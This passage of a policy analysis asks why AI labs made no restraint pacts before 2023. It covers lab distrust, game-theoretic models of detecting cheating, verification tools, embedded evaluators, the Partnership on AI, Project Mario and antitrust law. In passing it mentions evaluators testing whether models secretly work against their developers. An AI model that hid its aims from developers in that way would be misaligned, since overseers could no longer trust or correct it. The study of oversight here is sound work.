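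That paper appeared about three months before Brockman and Sutskever wrote that they feared Hassabis could create a dictatorship. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk, apparently with some pride, that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's published algorithms to teach simulated figures to run an obstacle course.

These collaborations show that distrust did not stop the labs from discussing safety. Legg could have taken a restraint proposal to Hassabis, and Amodei could have taken one to Altman. But writing a paper together requires much less trust than a restraint agreement, because neither lab had to delay anything and both could use the results whatever the other did next.

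The method also helped the labs compete. OpenAI later used a version of it to make ChatGPT more helpful and less likely to produce offensive answers. Joint safety research could therefore build trust between researchers while improving their employers' competing products.

### Whether distrust caused the rivalry

The documents behind this history come from a lawsuit in which Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's original purpose. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the advisory jury sided with Altman and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. Each side's lawyers chose exhibits that helped its case, and neither side had much reason to present friendly correspondence with DeepMind, so the exhibits may make relations look worse than they were.

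Mallaby gives the fullest account from DeepMind's side. He drew on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis and on other interviews, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. No comparable collection of DeepMind's internal emails about OpenAI is public. Musk testified, and Mallaby also reports, that OpenAI's creation badly damaged relations with Google's AI leaders. This is probably the most reliable part of the story, since Musk and Hassabis had opposing interests.

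It is less clear that distrust caused the competition, since founders who wanted to lead could have found reasons to distrust whoever was ahead. Musk's attempt to buy DeepMind suggests that he wanted control of AGI before he thought of building a rival. When Altman proposed in May 2015 that someone other than Google should build AI first, he made no specific complaint about DeepMind's safety work.

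OpenAI also benefited from looking safer than its rivals. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that "the moral high ground" was OpenAI's biggest tool. He thought that to keep it, OpenAI should put more effort into safety than the "fig leaf" Musk had noted at other institutions. A lab that recruits and raises money by looking safer than its rivals has little incentive to discover that they are more careful than it assumed.

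But the distrust was more than a sales pitch. Musk complained about mental stress in a private email about salaries, and Brockman and Sutskever risked losing Musk, their main donor, by telling him he might become a dictator. In the same message about the moral high ground, Brockman wrote, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He wanted OpenAI to make clear that it would not destroy the world in a close race. About ten weeks later, OpenAI partly did so by promising in its Charter to assist a rival.

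Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. If his hostility to Hassabis had been the main obstacle to an agreement, relations should have improved after he left. OpenAI's Charter, published less than two months later, was more conciliatory than his emails, but no agreement followed in almost five years. This suggests that his hostility was not decisive. The evidence is rough, however, and doesn't rule out distrust between the labs as a cause, because the remaining leaders had shared some of his fear and OpenAI soon took on investors who expected results.

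DeepMind and Anthropic had less reason to distrust each other than either had to distrust OpenAI, but they are not known to have made an agreement. The absence of a grudge was evidently not enough to produce one. Anthropic's founders had not started the company over a quarrel with DeepMind, and Amodei had worked at Google Brain and written a safety paper with Legg. Google also invested about $300 million in Anthropic, in a deal that became public in February 2023. However, the two labs had only two years to reach an agreement before 2023, and a pact without OpenAI would have left out the competitor they most needed to slow down.

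## The difficulty of checking a rival's precautions

Labs that distrust each other can still make an agreement if each can check that the other is keeping it. OpenAI did not need to trust DeepMind to accept a joint limit on training, as long as it could see that DeepMind was complying. Before 2023, however, labs could see much of what their rivals released but very little of what they were building.

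### What a lab could see

Before relying on a rival's promise of caution, a lab might want to know whether the rival was training a large system, how capable that system was, how much safety work the rival had done, and whether it had delayed a release for safety reasons.

Large training runs leave some traces. Labs published papers about many of their finished models, and in May 2020 Microsoft announced that it had built OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics processors. But the size of a computer doesn't show what its owner is running on it. DeepMind was even harder to monitor because it used the data centres of a parent company that needed enormous computing power for other purposes. A lab could also keep quiet about a run. OpenAI did not announce GPT-4 until March 2023, about seven months after the training run ended, so a rival that relied on public announcements would not have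 learned of the run until then.

Outsiders could test a model's capabilities once a lab sold access to it, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. For an unreleased model, they had only the results the lab chose to publish. Even tests run in good faith could badly underestimate a model. In 2022, researchers from the University of Tokyo and Google raised one OpenAI model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 18 to 79 per cent, without retraining it, by adding the words "Let's think step by step" to the problems.

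Safety work was probably the hardest of the four to judge. Outsiders could count a lab's safety papers, but a lab could run important tests without publishing them, or describe ordinary product work as safety. Two labs could honestly disagree about whether training from human feedback counted. Askell and colleagues point out that the decisions of neural networks are notoriously difficult to explain, and that a company may itself be misinformed about how safe its product is. A misinformed company can't give a rival a reliable account of that safety.

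Rivals can see when a lab releases a system, but they usually can't see why it chose that date. When Google kept LaMDA from the public, a rival could have attributed the decision to caution, technical trouble or fear for Google's search business. A lab could also present a delay as a precaution when the product wasn't ready. This makes it hard to check a promise to wait until a system is safe enough, but not a promise to wait until a fixed date such as 1 June.

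### How much checking is enough

Suppose a lab is tempted to cheat. If nobody notices, cheating pays 12, as racing did in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, while keeping the agreement pays 10. If the rival notices in time, it starts racing too, and both labs get 4. Let d be the probability of timely detection. The expected payoff from cheating is

12(1 − d) + 4d = 12 − 8d.

Cheating brings no advantage if this is at most 10, so d must be at least 0.25. That requirement is fairly modest, because three independent clues, each with a 10 per cent chance of exposing a secret training run, would together have a 27 per cent chance of exposing it.

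The required chance of detection rises quickly if detection comes late. Suppose the agreement lasts a year and a cheating lab builds its advantage evenly over that time. If the lab is caught after a fraction f of the year, it keeps that fraction of the extra eight points and ends up with 4 + 8f. The required chance of detection is then 0.25 / (1 − f).

| When the rival finds out | Chance of detection needed |
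|---|---|
| At once | 0.25 |
| After 3 months | 0.33 |
| After 6 months | 0.50 |
| After 9 months | 1.00 |
| Later than 9 months | No chance is high enough |

With a delay of seven months, like the one between the end of GPT-4's training and its announcement, the figure is 0.60.

A larger gain from cheating and the risk of false alarms also raise the required probability of detection, d. If undetected cheating yielded 20 instead of 12, d would have to be at least 0.625 even if detection were immediate. False alarms make honesty less rewarding. If a lab that keeps its promise has a one-in-five chance of a false accusation that ends the agreement, keeping the promise is worth only 8.8, and d must be at least 0.40.

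Checking also helps labs that don't want to cheat but fear their rival might. In the original assurance game, a lab that holds back alone gets nothing. If it has an even chance of catching the rival immediately, it gets 2 on average, and the expected payoff from racing against a cautious rival falls from 8 to 6. The trust threshold therefore drops from 0.67 to 0.33. Better checking could have offset much of the distrust between OpenAI and DeepMind, provided they were in an assurance game.

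### What lab researchers proposed in 2020

Some people at the labs saw the problem early. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) asked how a developer could verify that its competitors would follow best practices "rather than cut corners to gain an advantage". The report grew out of an April 2019 workshop, and its 59 authors included staff of OpenAI and Google Brain.

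*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) called on developers to make verifiable claims, which it defined as falsifiable statements that evidence can support or undermine. "We trained this model on no more than 1,000 chips for 30 days" would be a much better example than "We take safety seriously", if somebody could inspect the records.

Three of the paper's ten recommendations are most relevant to a restraint agreement. Third-party auditors would check a lab's claims, so rivals would not have to rely on the lab's own assessment. Detailed measurement of computing power would show how much a lab had used on a project. Secure hardware could provide evidence of what a chip had run, in principle without exposing everything else on it.

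These proposals were mostly first steps. Brundage and colleagues asked for a task force to research how to conduct and fund audits. They also asked at least one lab to measure the computing power used in a single project in great detail and report on whether others could do the same. The table shows how far six of the proposals had progressed by the end of 2022.

| Proposal | In practice by the end of 2022 |
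|---|---|
| Third-party audits | Informal trials at most, with no common standard |
| Red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) | OpenAI used outside testers before releasing its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 |
| Rewards for finding bias or safety flaws | Twitter ran a bias competition in 2021 |
| Sharing of incidents | The Partnership on AI launched a public database in 2020 |
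| Measurement of computing power | Labs published their own estimates for some models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM |
| Secure hardware | Nvidia announced an AI chip with such features, the H100, in March 2022 |

Companies mainly adopted practices that they could run on their own terms or that concerned products already in use. Audits and independent compute accounting, which a suspicious rival would have needed most, had hardly begun.

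### No agreed test for danger

An auditor also needs a standard to check against. Two labs in 2021 might have wanted to promise, for example, that neither would train a larger model once its current one could carry out a serious cyberattack unaided, but there was no accepted test for that ability. The usual benchmarks measured things like general knowledge and reading comprehension, and a high score on a law or chemistry exam doesn't show whether a model is dangerous.

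The first outside tests for dangerous capabilities at the labs were tentative. The non-profit evaluator METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tested early versions of GPT-4 for risky abilities. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early work with OpenAI and Anthropic as informal pilots. It also quotes ARC's caveat that a reliable judgment about GPT-4 would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning, which is extra training that can bring out abilities a model doesn't normally show.

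If a 2022 agreement had depended on a capability test, the labs could have argued over almost any result. They could have used computing power as a rough substitute, since it can be expressed as a number. But researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power, so a fixed limit would permit more capable systems every year.

Better tests have not ended such arguments. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), evaluators with extensive access to internal data agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. If crossing that threshold had been the trigger for a joint pause, a rival would have had grounds to say that the pause should have started months earlier.

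### What inspection gives away

An inspector who checks thoroughly whether a lab is keeping its promises also sees how the lab achieves its results. If DeepMind had sent an inspector to OpenAI in late 2019, DeepMind might have learned, months before OpenAI published GPT-3, that it was underestimating how much OpenAI was gaining from larger language models.

The lab with the better secrets has more to lose from inspection. If inspection reduces the value of joint restraint to the leading lab by 7 points in the two-lab game, restraint is worth only 3 to it, less than the 4 it gets when both labs race. The lab behind it might welcome the same inspection.

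A neutral inspector reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, as negotiations in 2026 showed. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI worried that evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals. The parties discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. One source said that judging risk can require the information a lab most wants to protect.

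Publishing evidence can also speed up the race that an agreement is supposed to slow. When METR investigated how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports Anthropic's reason, which was that the information could accelerate other developers. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster. Both reasons may well be true, but a rival cannot tell whether a given redaction protects the public or Anthropic's lead.

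### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators in the labs, as the first step in a wider plan for pacing. Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access". Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing at that point is too late. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, and many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.

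Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing what they cover. METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies.

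OpenAI followed on 16 November by making narrower agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

The terms restrict what these evaluators can report. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm a point. Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but concludes that they fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made a similar complaint in Boise State Public Radio's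 *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

Even limited access can tell outsiders a lot. METR's study of Anthropic's research began in August, before Amodei's proposal, and drew on staff interviews and internal data about training, computing power and unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the study's main estimate, that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A rival could hardly have worked this out from Anthropic's published models, and it was awkward for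 a company whose chief executive was calling for a slower pace.

But METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. If Anthropic and a rival had agreed to go no faster than 1.5 times that pace, METR's estimate would not have shown whether Anthropic was complying. The estimate would probably have justified more questions, and perhaps a closer inspection, but a rival that wanted to leave the agreement could have used it as an excuse.

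The independence of evaluators is also unsettled. Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and is paying it directly. The two companies already ran a joint business group, as Tom's Guide notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. A competitor deciding whether to slow down would have reason to discount a favourable report from an evaluator with such ties.

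The larger gap is that each evaluator mainly checks one lab's claims about itself, while a restraint agreement needs somebody to apply the same measure to all the parties. METR has arrangements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but according to Clubic, its team at Anthropic can't share what it sees even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. Such barriers protect trade secrets, but they would also make it hard to compare the two labs directly.

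### Tools for checking an agreement

Recent research offers more systematic methods, mostly for agreements between governments. Much of it focuses on AI chips, which inspectors can count and track far more easily than ideas. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) considers agreements that set a compute threshold, the amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible. Inspectors would have to account for all computing power above the threshold, using methods such as chip tracking and visits to data centres. The analysis covers technical feasibility but not legal and commercial obstacles, which may be the bigger ones for private labs. It also excludes consumer graphics cards.

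Inspectors who know where the chips are still need to find out what the owner is using them for. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of all the data that enters and leaves a cluster of AI chips, without relying on a processor that both sides trust. This would give inspectors raw evidence of how the owner had used the cluster, but someone would still have to work out from it whether the owner had kept the agreement.

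A lab can also get around a compute limit through research that makes better use of existing chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 kinds of mechanisms that governments could use to check compliance with limits on research itself. Before 2023, a lab could have carried out most of these checks on a competitor only if the competitor agreed.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls hardware checks feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice". The lab employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the frontier, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. If those tools were still lacking in 2026, a lab in 2020 had good reason to doubt that it could verify a limit on a rival's training or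 research.

### Promises that needed no inspector

Some useful promises would have required none of these tools. Two labs could have agreed not to open a chatbot to the general public before a fixed date, or to wait six months between announcing a language model and selling access to it. A company can't secretly release a product to the public, so a rival would have noticed a breach within hours. In the detection formula, d would have been close to 1 and the delay close to zero. Cheating would then have yielded about 4, compared with 10 for keeping the agreement.

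An agreement would still have needed careful wording. A limit on model size was easy to check for GPT-2, which people could download, but customers using GPT-3 over the internet couldn't count its parameters. A limit based on dates would have avoided this problem. Labs might also have argued over what counts as a public release, since companies often start with small trials, but they could have settled this in advance by setting a maximum number of users for a trial.

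The best reply is that such promises were easy to check because they covered so little. A lab could have kept to an agreed release date while training larger models in private, so a delay in selling chatbots would have done little to reassure a rival that feared losing the race to AGI. Although this is a serious weakness, a limit on releases would have covered the launch of ChatGPT, which did the most to intensify competition at the end of 2022. It would also have let the labs find out whether their rivals kept promises before anyone had to rely on one that was harder to check.

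No lab is known to have proposed even an agreement limited to releases. The difficulty of verification therefore explains the lack of agreements on training and safety work much better than it explains the lack of agreements on releases.

The labs probably also did less than they could about the harder cases. The METR team's arrangement at Anthropic depended on desks, laptops, accounts and a contract, and Anthropic announced it 33 days after Amodei's proposal. A lab could have offered something similar in 2020, when its own researchers were already recommending work on audits. It would have had trouble finding qualified inspectors, because hardly anyone outside the labs had experience testing such systems. But if the labs had badly wanted an agreement and lacked only a way to check it, they would have had a strong reason to start training and funding inspectors.

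## No body that could convene the labs or bind them

An outside inspector needs someone to appoint them and an agreed text to check the labs' conduct against. A convener can provide both, but no body did so for the AI labs before 2023. The leaders who worried most about safety also could not always make commitments on behalf of the companies that funded their work.

### What a convener adds

In the original assurance game, two labs each get a payoff of 4 if both race and 10 if both show restraint, but neither can safely stop racing first.

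A convener can remove the risk of going first by collecting signatures and bringing the agreement into force only when everyone has signed. A lab whose rival refuses to sign keeps racing and still gets 4. If the rival signs with probability p, and both then keep the agreement, signing is worth 10p + 4(1 − p), which is more than 4 whenever p is above zero. Without such an arrangement, a lab needs a probability of at least 0.67 that its rival will hold back before it is worth holding back itself.

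A single text also saves work, because four labs negotiating in pairs would need six sets of talks and might end up with six different wordings. Each lab also has to know that the others have accepted. If DeepMind agrees privately and OpenAI hears only a rumour of it, OpenAI may keep racing, and DeepMind, expecting this, may race too. A public signing removes that doubt, provided the signers have the authority to commit their companies.

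Signing is still easier than complying. Once the agreement is in force, each lab faces the original game again and has to be at least 67 per cent sure that the other will comply. A convener can help by monitoring the labs and penalising breaches. A two-point penalty for racing lowers T from 8 to 6 and P from 4 to 2, which reduces the trust threshold to 33 per cent. A four-point penalty reduces it to zero. A forum that can't monitor or punish anyone may still be enough for labs that trust each other fairly well, but it can't help labs in a prisoner's dilemma.

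### The Partnership on AI

The obvious candidate was the Partnership on AI, which Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced in September 2016. Its first co-chairs were Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, Suleyman (2016) described a non-profit forum for open discussion that would formulate best practices. Fortune (2016) reported that the Partnership did not intend to lobby governments. It became roughly the forum and source of advice that its founders wanted.

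The Partnership on AI launched without OpenAI, as Robotics 24/7's *Amazon, Google, Facebook, IBM, DeepMind, and Microsoft Form AI Non-Profit* noted, but OpenAI soon joined. The Partnership listed it as an existing partner in 2017, and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, was one of six directors from outside the large companies who joined the board early that year. DeepMind and OpenAI therefore had a regular point of contact little more than a year after Hassabis had taken OpenAI's launch as a betrayal.

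The Partnership on AI's board was poorly suited to negotiating a pact. Under the Partnership's *Transparency and Governance*, companies and non-profits hold equal numbers of seats, and Google and DeepMind share one that rotates between them each year. Directors approve the general strategy and admit new members, but they don't decide the outcome of individual projects. This protects the recommendations from the companies that fund them, but it also means that the companies' directors don't write the recommendations and the people who do have no authority over any lab.

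Members could also leave at any time. Baidu, the only Chinese member, joined in 2018 and later withdrew, citing high membership fees and its own finances, according to *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI*. The digital-rights group Access Now resigned in October 2020 after about a year, writing that it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". Access Now also had its own grievance. It wanted a ban on facial recognition, and the partnership had taken no position on whether anyone should use the technology, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change*. Its criticism still draws on first-hand experience with the companies, though it concerns human rights more than AGI.

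### The work on publication norms

The partnership came closest to the subject of restraint after OpenAI withheld GPT-2. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley's *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* describes a dinner the partnership hosted with OpenAI in early March 2019. The guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company that had made a breakthrough, for example in generating video or finding software flaws automatically. They had to decide whether to publish the paper, the code, the training data and the finished model.

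One difficulty, as with GPT-2, was that another lab might publish similar work within a few months or years. In a short survey of 20 researchers afterwards, some thought openness was still best in almost all cases, some favoured a review before publication, and others preferred sharing within trusted groups. But they agreed that if the field restricted publication, everyone should follow the same rules. The sample was small and, as Leibowicz and colleagues say, unscientific. Still, people who would accept limits only if they applied to everyone are natural candidates for a restraint agreement.

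The Partnership on AI's staff understood the problem. *Publication Norms for Responsible AI*, which the partnership published, gives examples of what can go wrong without coordination. In the first, an organisation delays a release to work on safeguards, and a competitor uses the delay to launch a similar system without such safeguards. In the two-lab game this is S, the worst outcome for the cautious lab.

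The same document contains most of the parts of a workable agreement. A developer could announce a release date in advance and use the time to prepare. A pool of experts could advise on difficult cases, under non-disclosure agreements to prevent leaks to competitors, and developers who followed the advice might receive a certificate. OpenAI and DeepMind could have agreed to send their largest language models to such a panel and wait three months for its opinion. The partnership offered these ideas as optional services and did not ask its members to commit to any of them.

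The main result, the Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, appeared in May 2021, more than two years after the dinner. It makes six recommendations, including that researchers report how much computing power they used and discuss possible harms, that research leaders review those harms earlier, and that conferences set up a separate process for risky papers. None of them would set a common limit for competing companies. The paper leaves rules for releasing products to later work, so a lab could have followed all six recommendations and still rushed its products to market. By then, OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 for almost a year.

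The partnership also suggested exploring an advisory body for AI like the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises on biological research that others could misuse. It hoped the field would act before a disaster, unlike the American government, which had waited until the anthrax attacks of 2001. But it doubted how much such a body could achieve. The biosecurity board once recommended redacting parts of a study, then changed its mind after seeing a revised manuscript, so nobody found out whether the scientists would have complied. An advisory body for AI would have faced the same uncertainty while advising much richer organisations.

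### The Future of Life Institute's conferences

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was better at bringing the right people together. Hassabis and Musk both attended its first conference on AI, in Puerto Rico in January 2015, before OpenAI existed. Two years later, at Asilomar, they sat on the same panel about superintelligence. FLI held a third meeting in January 2019, again in Puerto Rico.

No company or government had authorized the Future of Life Institute (FLI) to negotiate. Guests attended its meetings as individuals. The meetings lasted only a few days and had no permanent staff to turn a text such as the Asilomar principle against racing into terms that companies could sign. DeepMind also had some reason to doubt FLI's neutrality, because Elon Musk had given the institute $10 million for research grants in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI.

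FLI could sometimes get a company to sign a commitment. In July 2018 it published a pledge not to take part in developing or using lethal autonomous weapons, and DeepMind signed as an organisation, along with well over 100 others. The pledge covered definite conduct, and its signatories were public. DeepMind gave up little by signing, since it did not make weapons. FLI had shown that it could perform three of a convener's functions, at least when the signatories had little to lose. It did not try a similar pledge on training or releases before 2023.

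### What governments did

Unlike either organisation, governments could summon the heads of companies, demand information and fine those who broke the rules. Before 2023 the American and British governments made very little use of these powers on the labs.

The Obama administration held public workshops on AI in 2016 and published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* that October. The report concluded that long-term worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy, but recommended that industry keep the government informed about progress towards major milestones. Donald Trump signed an executive order in 2019 that aimed to keep the United States ahead in AI, and in 2020 the White House told agencies to avoid rules that would needlessly hold back innovation. The Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published in October 2022,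 was not binding and dealt mainly with issues such as discrimination and privacy.

That same month, the administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. This showed that the government could impose costly limits on companies when it saw a threat to national security. But the threat it saw was China's progress, and it did not limit how fast American labs could move.

Britain set up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in 2018 to advise ministers. In its 2021 National AI Strategy, the government said it took the long-term risk of non-aligned AGI seriously, which was unusual for an official document at the time. Little changed for the labs, however, and a July 2022 policy paper left AI to existing regulators and initially proposed no new law.

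There is no public record of either government inviting the labs to negotiate joint limits in these years. The table compares what the three kinds of body did before 2023.

| Function | Partnership on AI | Future of Life Institute | US and UK governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather people with authority | Partly: senior staff, on a board that made no pacts | Partly: lab leaders, as individuals | Not to negotiate limits |
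| Settle one text | Yes, as advice | Yes, as principles and a weapons pledge | No |
| Make acceptance known | No | Yes, through public signatures | No |
| Monitor the parties | No | No | No |
| Attach a cost to breach | No | No | No, though they could have legislated |

Government inaction looks like the most serious of these gaps, because only a government could have performed the last two functions against a company's wishes. When the White House convened AI companies in 2023 and again in 2026, they signed voluntary texts. It could probably have convened them in 2019 too. But low urgency explains much of the government's inaction then, since there was no popular chatbot to worry officials and most experts were telling them that human-level AI was decades away.

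### Project Mario

Even a good convener would have had trouble with DeepMind, because its founders did not control it. They had sold it to Google in 2014, and Google's safety board for DeepMind achieved little at its meeting at SpaceX. The founders then spent years negotiating for a more independent structure, an effort they called Project Mario.

Sebastian Mallaby gives the fullest account in *The Infinity Machine*. DeepMind's founders proposed a board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet (Google's parent company) and three independents. By 2016 the two sides had a term sheet, a usually non-binding outline of a deal's main points.

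If such a board had decided by simple majority, neither side could have won with its own votes alone. To delay a model against Alphabet's wishes, DeepMind's three members would have needed the votes of two of the three independents. If each independent had a 70 per cent chance of supporting the delay, and each decided separately, DeepMind would have won about 78 per cent of the time. A rival would have had some reason to take a promise from Hassabis seriously. But Alphabet would still have paid for the computers, and could have retaliated when DeepMind next asked for money.

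Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive since 2015, objected to the plan. He had reason to, because Google was building AI into its search engine and other products, and an independent DeepMind might have refused to help or used research that Google had funded for its own aims. DeepMind's leaders prepared to leave with money from outside investors if they could not get what they wanted.

If DeepMind had left Google, restraint might have been harder. Google would have kept Google Brain, so OpenAI would have faced two independent rivals instead of two labs with the same parent company. DeepMind would also have had new investors to satisfy, much as OpenAI did after 2019.

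Hassabis told staff on a video call in April 2021 that Google had called off the talks and DeepMind would stay, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). The founders had argued that no single company should control such powerful AI, and one of their ideas was a legal structure that non-profits use. Instead, Hassabis said, an ethics board staffed mostly by senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain to "significantly accelerate" its progress, according to Alba and Love's *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (2023).

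Mallaby's sources included Hassabis and his estranged co-founder Suleyman, so his account may cover DeepMind's motives more fully than Google's. But the *Journal* had reported the failed talks five years earlier, citing people familiar with them, and both accounts describe the same outcome.

This outcome mattered a good deal to a rival. If OpenAI was 90 per cent sure that Hassabis would want to keep a promise and 70 per cent sure that Google would let him, it would have put the chance that DeepMind would hold back at 63 per cent, just below the trust threshold. Better relations between Hassabis and OpenAI's founders could have raised OpenAI's confidence in him, but not in Google.

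Without a binding structure, DeepMind's founders had to rely on their influence inside Google, which later events suggest was limited. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a 2026 commentary, describes how Google agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons, although Hassabis had sold DeepMind on the condition that this would not happen. In August 2026 he stepped down as chief executive and became DeepMind's chairman, as Axios reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). He kept a senior role at Alphabet, so he had not lost his influence, but a rival can't rely on one person's position to sustain a long agreement.

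A formal structure might have disappointed the founders too. OpenAI already had much of what DeepMind wanted, because a non-profit board had ultimate control of the company. When that board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within five days. The board had the legal power to overrule the company's leader but could not make the staff and investors accept its decision.

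### Cause or symptom

Companies don't need a convener to make an agreement. Google and Samsung, which competed in smartphones, negotiated a broad patent licence directly and signed it in January 2014. Two AI labs could have done the same, and a clause saying that the contract took effect once both had signed would have removed the danger of going first. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic already knew each other, and neither company had a parent that could forbid a deal.

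The labs could also have created a body if they had wanted one. Large competitors did set up and fund a joint organisation, the Partnership on AI, for discussion and advice. DeepMind and OpenAI are not known to have asked it to do more after both had joined. If the lack of a venue had been the main obstacle, there should be some record of a lab looking for one, such as a proposal that the partnership rejected or a request for the government to host talks. The closest thing to such a record is the public letter on regulation that Altman put off in 2015.

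An outside convener might still have helped. A lab that proposes a slowdown may look as if it is falling behind, which could discourage investors and recruits. After the quarrels of 2015, DeepMind might also have seen a proposal from OpenAI as a trick. A respected outsider could have made the same proposal without either problem. Such small obstacles can matter when nobody is very eager to begin, and the labs would have found it hard to refuse an invitation from the White House.

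Even so, the lack of a body to convene or bind the labs was mostly a result of other obstacles to agreement. The labs had places to meet and chose to use them for principles, research and advice. An active convener might have produced a modest agreement, perhaps on releases, but probably not one on training, because the labs would still have had trouble checking each other's compliance and at least some of their leaders wanted to be first.

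DeepMind's lack of authority over its own future was a more genuine cause. Its founders spent years on Project Mario, an effort to limit Google's control of DeepMind, and this is much better evidence that they wanted binding limits than any statement they signed. But there is no sign that they planned to use any independence they gained to make a pact with OpenAI. DeepMind's position also doesn't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic made no agreement in 2021 and 2022.

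Labs could have partly made up for the lack of an enforcer by writing penalties into a contract and having an arbitrator decide whether anyone had broken it. But the penalties would be useful only if a court would enforce them, and courts can refuse to enforce a contract in which competitors agree to hold back their products.

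## Antitrust law as an obstacle

Courts refuse to enforce agreements that break antitrust law, so if two labs had signed an illegal pact, neither could have relied on a court to penalize the other for breaking it. The labs might also have had to pay fines and damages, which would have made a pact less attractive even to labs that trusted each other.

In the original two-lab game, joint restraint pays 10 and racing against a cautious rival pays 8. Let c be the expected legal cost of joint restraint, meaning the chance of losing a case multiplied by the loss. The trust threshold is then

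p* = 4 / (6 − c).

A 10 per cent chance of losing ten points makes c equal to 1 and raises the threshold from 0.67 to 0.80. A 20 per cent chance makes c equal to 2, and the lab then gains nothing from restraint even if it is certain that its rival will hold back. If c is between two and six points, the law would have turned an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which both labs are better off if both hold back than if both race, but each does best by racing while the other holds back.

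### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". American courts have long read this as covering only unreasonable restraints. A violation requires an agreement between separate parties, but the agreement need not be in writing, and a court can infer it from the parties' behaviour. Labs could therefore lawfully delay a model on their own, even while watching each other, because independent decisions are not an agreement. DeepMind and Google Brain could also have coordinated freely, because the Supreme Court has treated a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary as a single party since 1984.

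Some agreements between competitors are illegal "per se", so companies cannot defend them by citing good intentions or results. The main examples are fixing prices, rigging bids, dividing up customers and limiting output. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A lab would much prefer the rule of reason because it could at least explain the agreement's purpose, though this might take years of litigation.

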